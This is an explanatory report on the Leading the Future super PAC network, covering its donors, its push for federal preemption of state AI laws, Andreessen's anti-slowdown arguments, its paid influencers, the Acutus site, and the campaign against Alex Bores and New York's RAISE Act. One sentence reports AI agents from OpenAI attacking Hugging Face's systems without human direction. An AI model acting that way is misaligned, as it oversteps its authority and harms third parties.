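# Leading the Future: the AI industry's super PAC network and its campaign against AI safety regulation

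## Who funds Leading the Future, how it is organised and what it wants

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that spends money on elections to keep the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) light and national. Its parent committee registered on 15 August 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees money in federal elections. Most of its reported money comes from the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The network's main demand is one federal framework for AI that would displace the stricter laws some states have passed. In the 2026 midterm elections it supported candidates of both parties and spent heavily against one, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores.

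### Outside money in US elections

US law caps what a person may give to a candidate, but not what people and companies may spend on elections independently of the candidates. Corporations gained this freedom in 2010 through the Supreme Court's decision in Citizens United v. FEC. This spending usually goes through a super PAC (political action committee), which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A super PAC must name its donors and report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) its independent expenditures, such as television advertisements that urge people to vote for or against someone.

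A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that can engage in politics without disclosing its donors. Critics call its spending "dark money". When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public learns the nonprofit's name but not who funded it. Both networks that fought over AI in 2026 combine super PACs with a 501(c)(4).

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. Where Congress has not used it, each state may write its own rules. Several have done so for AI, creating what the industry calls a "patchwork".

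### The committees and the people who run them

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, held talks before Leading the Future launched. The two consultants who lead the network come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Vlasto had also been chief spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Lehane helped launch.

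The parent committee collects the large gifts and passes them on. American Mission, which registered on 20 August 2025, spends on Republican candidates, and Think Big, which registered on 15 October, spends on Democrats. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that presses for disclosure of political money, pointed out that their mission statements are nearly identical. The division lets the same donors advertise in both parties' primaries without voters in either seeing a committee that also helps the other side. American Mission Florida, a state committee, works in Florida's elections. Late in the campaign, the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. It began advertising in mid-October 2026.

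Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, tries to influence public opinion, partly by paying social media influencers. Nathan Leamer directs the group, which does not publish its donors.

### What donors pledged and what they gave

The published funding totals for Leading the Future measure different things. At its launch in August 2025, the network announced "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed", according to a statement in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). That figure counted pledges. Early in 2026 the network told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that its super PACs and nonprofits together had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. By April 2026 the announced figure was more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles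 up*. Some accounts wrongly date the $140 million figure to the launch.

The FEC filings are firmer and show less. The parent committee took in about $50.3 million in 2025 and $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, interest included. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on FEC records, and Campaign Legal Center give the main gifts:

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
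| 22 August 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 |
| 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
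| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz, credited half each to Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |

Two thirds of the parent committee's contributions therefore came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and nearly all the rest from the Brockmans. The Andreessen Horowitz money is easy to count twice because Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March, lists the firm's $25 million once as a single contribution and again as two personal shares of $12.5 million. Campaign Legal Center listed $50 million from the firm and another $50 million from its founders, but the total from both was $50 million.

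As of December 2026, the network's super PACs had reported $80.8 million in contributions by Citation Needed's count, about $60 million less than the network had announced in April. Build American AI may have received much of the difference, and some of it may have been pledged but not yet paid. Public records don't show how much of the difference each accounts for.

OpenAI is not among the parent committee's reported donors. Brockman gave in a personal capacity, but has said this political spending serves OpenAI's mission. Lehane advised Brockman on the spending and also took part in the talks before the launch, so OpenAI's distance from the network lies more in who formally donated than in who was involved.

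The parent committee gave equal amounts to Think Big and American Mission. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows $5 million to each on 15 December 2025 and again on 24 February 2026. Each received another $10 million in the second quarter, which left the parent with $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

### The Fairshake model

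The network took its method from Fairshake, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) described the method as gathering a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and giving freely to allies and possible allies in both parties. The size of the fund matters as much as the spending, because a legislator who has watched it defeat a colleague can be deterred without further spending. Giving to both parties also means the industry has someone to talk to whichever party wins.

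Few voters choose a member of Congress based on cryptocurrency policy, so Fairshake mostly ran advertisements about other issues. The AI committees have also been free to run advertisements that don't mention AI. In May 2026 the Washington Post published an article on why a technology-industry super PAC was running advertisements about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

Critics object that voters judge a candidate on one subject while the sponsor is buying influence on another. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups AI donors with the oil and pharmaceutical industries, and counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, which supports the opposing side. The method is legal, and Leading the Future said publicly at its launch that it would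 oppose politicians who support policies it considers harmful to innovation.

### One national rule

In an April 2026 statement quoted by Axios, Moffatt and Vlasto said they would judge candidates on their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI that creates American jobs" and protects users and families. In its launch announcement, the network opposed policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep AI's benefits from reaching people.

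The case for a single national rule starts from the fact that a developer releases a model to the whole country at once. If several states each demand different safety documents, deadlines and incident reports, the developer has to satisfy all of them, and the strictest state in effect makes policy for people who never elected its legislature. A large company can hire lawyers to handle this, but a start-up may decide not to enter the market. The network also argues that delay at home hands the lead to China. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that the network defended AI's growth as critical to countering China. Its argument about jobs rests on the scale of the investment, which the launch announcement put at hundreds of billions of dollars a year in infrastructure alone.

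The argument about start-ups is weaker against some of the disputed laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, requires only large developers to have safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A larger problem is that "a national framework" can mean a strict federal law or a nearly empty one. Either would help companies tired of complying with many rules, but only a strict one would help people who want protection from dangerous systems. The network's public statements set out few of the duties it would accept in exchange for ending state laws.

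The network's chief goal is a federal statute that would displace the states' AI laws, which Congress had still not passed by December 2026. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot void a state law by itself.

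### Public First and Anthropic's money

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded a network called Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It is organised similarly, with Jobs and Democracy PAC supporting Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supporting Republicans, and Public First PAC supporting both. The 501(c)(4) above them, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to quash state AI laws, as Reuters (2026) reported. It backed candidates including Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee.

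Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and the same amount again in July. Reuters and others at first took the February gift to be money for candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company had barred the use of that gift in federal elections. In July Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to help elect any federal, state or local candidate.

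The condition restricts Public First Action less than it may appear to, because if Anthropic's money pays for the policy work, the group can spend other donors' gifts on elections. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had given only $20 million by then. Most of the other donors are unknown, even though the group campaigns for transparency. In the second quarter it passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily in support of Bores.

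Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave Public First PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million in the second quarter. OpenAI's president and some of its staff were therefore funding opposite sides. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about $27.4 million by Leading the Future and $23.3 million by Public First, a smaller gap than their bank balances suggest.

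The two sides' stated goals overlap in places. Both say they want the United States to stay ahead of China and AI to be safe for the public, and both supported the Oklahoma Republican candidate Kevin Hern. They disagree about preemption and how much power a government should have. Anthropic wants developers to submit the most capable models to independent evaluation, and wants governments to be able to fine companies and, ultimately, block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. It also favours tighter export controls on advanced chips as the way to keep the lead over China. Leading the Future's launch statement emphasised removing constraints and delays at home.

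### How far the label "tech right" fits

Commentators use "tech right" for the technology investors and executives who moved towards Trump and the Republicans around 2024 and who oppose most regulation of their industry. Several of the network's donors fit this description. Andreessen, who wrote a 2023 manifesto against slowing technology down, supported Trump in 2024, and Brockman has given millions to Trump's cause. The network's policy positions also started close to the administration's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that the network would align on regulation with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

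The White House, however, did not treat the network as an ally. On 24 October 2025 NBC News reported that the new super PAC had irked Trump's staff, and its headline quoted the phrase "slap in the face". The network planned to support candidates of both parties in elections that would decide whether Trump's party kept Congress. In March 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a separate group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend $100 million promoting the administration's AI agenda and to score lawmakers on their support for it. Sacks welcomed the group. It started slowly; Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found a defunct PAC and a little-watched YouTube video.

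Leading the Future's spending leans right, but it supports candidates from both parties. By Citation Needed's count, it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. It also spent $8.2 million opposing Democrats, all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans. The label "tech right" describes its largest donors and their view of regulation fairly well, but not the whole organisation, because half of its leadership is Democratic and more than a third of its spending in support of candidates was for Democrats.

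### The complaint about Delaware companies

In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate American Mission and Think Big for hiding whom they pay. Federal law requires a committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. American Mission had paid 94.4 per cent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, and Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, more than $10.5 million in all. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. Campaign Legal Center could find no clients for either outside the Leading the Future network. Yet the two super PACs reported paying them for an unusual range of services, including polling, television advertising, text messages and banking fees.

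Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee need not list the subcontractors its supplier hires if the supplier is separate from the committee, bargains with it at arm's length and expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies fail this test and merely pass money to firms whose names the super PACs should have reported. Without those names, outsiders cannot tell whether a super PAC shares a consultant with a campaign, which is one way the two could illegally coordinate.

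The evidence is circumstantial because Campaign Legal Center does not know who owns or runs the companies. The precedents are mixed. The FEC has acted against campaigns that used a supplier to disguise payments, including Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign. But in 2022, three commissioners said they had voted to dismiss a similar complaint because, in their view, a committee must report the payments its supplier makes to others only if the supplier is merely a conduit. Campaign Legal Center has challenged that dismissal in court.

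The payments continued after the complaint. By late October they had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and no FEC ruling on the complaint has become public.

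## The argument against slowing AI, and the portrayal of safety advocates as doomers

Two years before Marc Andreessen helped fund Leading the Future, he argued against slowing AI in two essays. *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), responded to the main fears about AI and explained why, in his view, people spread them. That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended the argument to technology as a whole and likened some of the deaths he expected from a slowdown to murder.

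The network's launch release doesn't cite the manifesto, and it uses neither "doomer" nor "effective altruist". The link between the essays and the network is an inference from their shared funder and similar arguments. In the June essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI and promised more jobs at higher wages, and the network makes both points. His firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026, six weeks before the firm gave the network $25 million, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026) reposted a 2023 conversation in which the two men answered listeners' questions about the manifesto. But Greg Brockman, the other main donor, has explained his gifts in terms of OpenAI's mission, so the manifesto is better read as one funder's view than as the network's programme.

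### The argument, premise by premise

Andreessen's argument about AI has four steps:

1. Growth makes people's lives better, and technology is its only lasting source.
2. AI can prevent deaths.
3. Any slowing of AI therefore costs lives.
4. Causing those deaths is a form of murder.

He reaches the first by elimination. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, which leaves technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value and the rest goes to society. This is largely right as a description of the past three centuries, but it is a claim about technology on average and can't settle whether one particular technology is dangerous. Andreessen also claims more than history supports when he writes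 that more technology can solve every material problem. Fortune (2023) noted that he describes markets and innovation as an endless upward spiral without mentioning hundreds of years of market crashes.

For the second step, Andreessen lists causes of death that AI could address, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war. The examples are plausible, but they concern particular uses of AI, while he treats AI as a single thing that either speeds up or slows down. Showing that a law such as New York's RAISE Act causes deaths would require showing that it delays a medical or safety tool, and by how much, which Andreessen doesn't attempt for any law.

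The third step, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", accounts only for the benefits that a delay would postpone. A delay may also prevent deaths from accidents or misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and that a year's delay would lower the chance of an accident that kills 100 million people. The delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered that chance by more than one percentage point. If nobody uses the extra year to make AI safer, the chance may not fall at all. The dispute is therefore about how large the danger is and whether delay reduces it, and the manifesto gives no estimate of either.

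Andreessen's best evidence that caution has victims is nuclear power. He blames the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should hold back a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe, for preventing the large-scale use of a clean energy source. Officials do tend to overlook deaths caused by delay, because nobody can name the people who would have lived. That is a good reason to count those deaths, but the count must also include the victims of accidents.

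He leaves out the deaths that others fear most because, as he wrote in the June essay, the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also called the fear unscientific and asked what would falsify it. That objection is fair, and people who warn of catastrophe should answer it. Laws that make developers report serious incidents would help them do so. Events have since weakened his argument about control. A system doesn't have to be alive to cause harm while pursuing a task, and in 2026, as the newsletter Obsolete recounted, OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them.

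Andreessen does accept one of the dangers, writing in the a16z essay that there is "no question" AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposes enforcing existing laws, which already make it a crime to build a bioweapon, and using AI for defence. But given that danger, a slowdown that kept a dangerous capability from terrorists until defences were ready could save lives, so his claim about "any deceleration" is too strong.

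The word "murder" is the weakest part of the argument. Murder ordinarily means deliberately killing someone, and a regulator who delays a product hasn't killed the people it might have saved. If failing to prevent a death were murder, an investor who put money into software instead of malaria nets would be guilty too. Some philosophers hold that letting people die is as bad as killing them, but on that view the accusation also applies to a developer who rushes out an unsafe system.

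404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* read the passage as an attack on regulation. Andreessen wrote of "deceleration" and didn't mention regulation there, but a law that slowed development would fit his description. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed Andreessen's claim that techno-optimism is a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy". The manifesto supports both descriptions in Meyer's title, since Andreessen lists socialism and "statism" among his enemies and imagines a population of 50 billion or more.

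According to Wikipedia's article on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, responded to the manifesto with counterarguments, and Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter. Andreessen did discuss the June essay at length in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, whose interviewer generally agreed with him about AI but pressed him on the argument.

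### Andreessen's enemies, and his account of their motives

In the manifesto, Andreessen wrote that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also counted central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and experts insulated from the consequences of their advice as enemies. The list groups people who fear human extinction with people who moderate social media, although the two groups have little in common and often disagree.

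He was more personal in the June essay, where he sorted people who call for AI regulation into sincere believers and those who stand to gain, and predicted that the second group would get what it wanted. He borrowed the distinction from economists' accounts of alcohol prohibition in the 1920s, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers exploited for profit.

He then offered three explanations for warnings that AI could kill everyone. He said that some of the people building AI dramatise its dangers to advertise the importance of their own work, and that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". He also said that concern about AI risk had become an apocalyptic cult whose wealthy donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

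Each explanation may fit some people, but none of them bears on whether the warnings are true. Andreessen himself conceded that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". The question of who profits also applies to his own side, since a venture capital firm with large AI investments gains from light regulation.

### Who in the network says "doomer"

The documented uses of "doomer" come from Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, not the super PAC. In *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work*, a Washington Examiner opinion article dated 1 May 2026, its director, Nathan Leamer, accused China of "exporting the doomer playbook back at us" and called the movement to halt data centre construction "a foreign-policy gift to Beijing". He also told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was "pushing AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences", as quoted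 in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

Leamer uses "doomer" broadly. The word usually refers to people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, but most of his article is about data centres and electricity. He counts 142 activist groups in 24 states and $64 billion of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, and attributes this to doomers. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its effect on power bills may have no opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction.

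Leamer's evidence for the link to Beijing is that Chinese state media also complain about American data centres. He adds that Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a moratorium on large ones, appeared at an event with two Chinese academics. Similar complaints don't show that Americans took theirs from China. Leamer has a better argument about relocation, which is that a moratorium would stop only American construction and China would build the capacity instead. NonZero, a newsletter critical of Leamer, accepts that data centres can move abroad but concludes that countries therefore need an international agreement. Leamer's point is hard to answer if such an agreement is impossible, but portraying contact with Chinese researchers as disloyal makes one less likely.

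NonZero compared these tactics to McCarthyism, the American campaign against suspected communists in the 1950s. It cited a post in which Leamer called the academics members of "CCP-controlled organizations", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. The newsletter acknowledged that Leamer, unlike Joseph McCarthy, had not tried to get anyone fired for their views.

### Did donors manufacture the concern?

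In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, blamed hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He claimed that a few donors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, pay for much of the work on AI risk, and that this money turned the public against AI. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of AI safety groups who has mapped their funding. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported the claim under a sarcastic headline about a "$1 billion plot".

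The first part is well documented. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an account of AI lobbying in Washington, put its grants in the field at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many safety organisations would be much smaller without this support, and readers of their work have reason to want to know about it.

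Some published totals are much less useful. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a campaign group hostile to effective altruism, announced that groups working "under the guise of 'AI safety'" had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The New York Post's summary of the same report, which Pixel Envy quoted, put the donor network's total spending at $5.9 billion and its political donations at about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animal welfare, so the larger total can't measure spending on AI.

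Nobody has shown the second part, that the grants caused public distrust. A map of grants doesn't show whom the recipients persuaded. Showing causation would require evidence that people who encountered the funded groups' work became more hostile than similar people who did not, or that opinion shifted after the money arrived and for the reasons those groups gave.

Grants also do not easily explain why some people who build AI believe it is dangerous. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement about being able to slow AI development. Their salaries depend on building AI, so their concern runs against their financial interest, and "paid to be doomers" describes them poorly. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic the same year and wrote in a post that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Obsolete reported that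 conspiracy theories about the post followed, and argued that no artificial campaign could have brought it more than 100 million views in a day. People who sincerely hold this belief can still be wrong about the danger.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that rivals can't afford to follow. Andreessen's example in the a16z essay is American banking reform after the 2008 crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks shaped the law and are now much larger. He predicted that a few big AI companies would likewise form a cartel protected by safety rules. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying that it was using fear to obtain regulation that would hurt start-ups.

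Anthropic has a possible commercial motive for supporting safety laws. It already publishes safety policies and tests its models, so a law requiring every developer to do so would cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. But the RAISE Act covers only large developers, so it would do little to keep start-ups out. The law could still burden a large rival that has invested less in safety, though a sincere supporter would also want it to do that. Anthropic's support for the law therefore doesn't reveal its motive, and it is more useful to ask whether a given rule reduces risk enough to justify its cost.

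### Paid influencers

Build American AI has also promoted its views through people who don't appear to speak for it. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED (*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*) that the group was funding a two-phase social media campaign. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI and innovation. In the second, marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video about the threat from China.

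SM4, the agency running the campaign, invited Lorenz herself to take part. One of its staff described the aim, and several other creators confirmed that they had received similar offers. Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a group critical of the industry, reprinted parts of the report. In one sample script, the speaker says she has "just learned" that China could take American jobs and her children's personal data, and ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A briefing document set out plans to expand the campaign from left-leaning women who post about family life to left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle accounts.

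Tech Oversight Project called the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which is not quite accurate for the two that Lorenz described in detail. Megan Linke and Uche Madson, who had 412,000 Instagram followers, both labelled their posts as advertisements. But they did not tell viewers that the sponsor was a political group with an interest in AI law.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In June it added that it does not direct the network's activities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, has said that he has given the network no feedback since its launch. These denials are consistent with the public filings, but Obsolete collected reasons people in Washington doubt them. Leamer had called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, which OpenAI disputed. The policy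 strategist Dave Kasten said that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants.

### The anonymous accounts

Lorenz later worked with Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, to investigate two accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked safety advocates, and @JonathanDoomer posed as one. Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI, according to Obsolete, which quoted their findings.

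@JonathanDoomer's posts were often violent. Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the account responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". It also claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling of their data centres. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman. If Build American AI was behind the account, it was helping to create the extremism that its allies attributed to their opponents. Obsolete's report describes the posts in more detail than the evidence for who ran the account, so the link to Build American AI rests on Lorenz and Johnston's investigation.

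In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) wrote that another anonymous account, Doomer Daylight, repeats the network's arguments, and that an account using AI-generated posts had targeted him. Repeating the same arguments is weak evidence of common control, since unpaid supporters also repeat them.

### The Wire by Acutus

Johnston's article was mainly about The Wire by Acutus, a news site that launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months without naming a reporter or editor. He began investigating after a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, asking for a written interview. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a similar approach in February, for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

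The evidence that software wrote the site's articles is strong. A detection program classed 69 per cent of them as fully AI-generated and another 28 per cent as partly so. Such programs make mistakes, but Johnston also found that the site's public code contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site's records showed that the typical article completed editorial review in 44 seconds. The site published 42 articles while the automated reviewer's verdict on them was still "needs_revision".

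John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate, said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The site Acutus then named the clients of his unrelated video business and reported that it had asked them whether they intended to keep working with him.

Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site was circumstantial. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. About 15 per cent of the articles concerned AI, and these often matched the network's positions. Many others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency companies or Republican Senate candidates, which suggests that a public relations firm was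 using the site for several clients. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun".

Leading the Future acknowledged that one of its vendors had used the site, but said the vendor did so "without our knowledge". It said that it had not known of the site and had ended the vendor's engagement. No public evidence shows that the network ordered or approved the articles, or that it owned the site. Tech Oversight Project went beyond the evidence when it said that Leading the Future was behind the site, as did PauseAI when it wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead to OpenAI.

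## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores was the first candidate Leading the Future named as a target, and the only one it paid to oppose. He represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly and has a master's degree in computer science. Before he was elected in 2022, he worked in technology, including more than four years at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to WYSU (2026). The seat is safe for Democrats, so the primary would in effect choose the next member of Congress.

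In November 2025, Bores said he was "very bullish on the power of AI," but added that the abilities that might cure diseases might also help someone build a biological weapon (Newsio, 2025). He and state senator Andrew Gounardes had sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, to manage that risk.

### The RAISE Act as passed and as signed

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. In New York a governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed, and Governor Kathy Hochul did so before signing it on 19 December. The agreed amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two texts, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differ a good deal:

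| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus some smaller models derived from them | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Companies with the full duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included |
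| What they must publish | A safety and security protocol | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
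| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The largest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described the ban as a way to make companies follow their own safety policies. The law still does this in part, because the attorney general can fine a large company that breaks its own framework. But the company writes the framework, and the law doesn't stop it from setting a lenient standard.

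The law kept the 72-hour deadline but applies it to fewer events. The June bill would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result of the theft. The law is stricter than the bill in a few other ways. It counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured in one incident, while the bill's threshold was 100. It also requires large developers to send a new state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller companies that train such models must publish basic facts about them and report incidents, but the attorney general can fine only the large ones.

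Hochul's first rewrite would have weakened the bill more than the final text did. It allowed 15 days for reporting incidents, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the final text took much of its wording from California's AI safety law but kept several provisions of the original bill.

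Bores had already lost some of what he wanted before the bill passed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, an interview about the proposal, he stressed third-party audits and whistleblower protection, but the June bill contained neither. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that corporate lobbying and political activism had undercut many of his accomplishments in the later revisions. The same article described Leading the Future's three-month campaign to change the act through advertising and messages to voters. Bores was more positive about the final deal. The American Prospect quoted him as saying "we defeated last-ditch attempts" by the industry. During the campaign, Bores (2026) called the act the strongest AI safety law in the country. That is fair in comparison with California, but the law is much weaker than the bill he had passed six months earlier.

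### Why Leading the Future chose him

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead the network, named Bores as a target on 17 November 2025, while the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*, a reprint of a CNBC report, quoted them calling the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. They also said such bills limit growth, leave users open to foreign manipulation and undermine national security. Bores replied that "they are telling on themselves" if they are afraid of being regulated by people who understand their business.

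The complaint about slowing progress had some merit against the June bill. The bill did not define an "unreasonable risk", and a company that misjudged one could have faced a $10 million penalty and a court order. A cautious company might have held a model back to avoid testing the term in court. The amended law removes that problem. Most of its remaining requirements concern disclosure, and the legislature noted in the preamble that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. For a company just large enough to be subject to all the requirements, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

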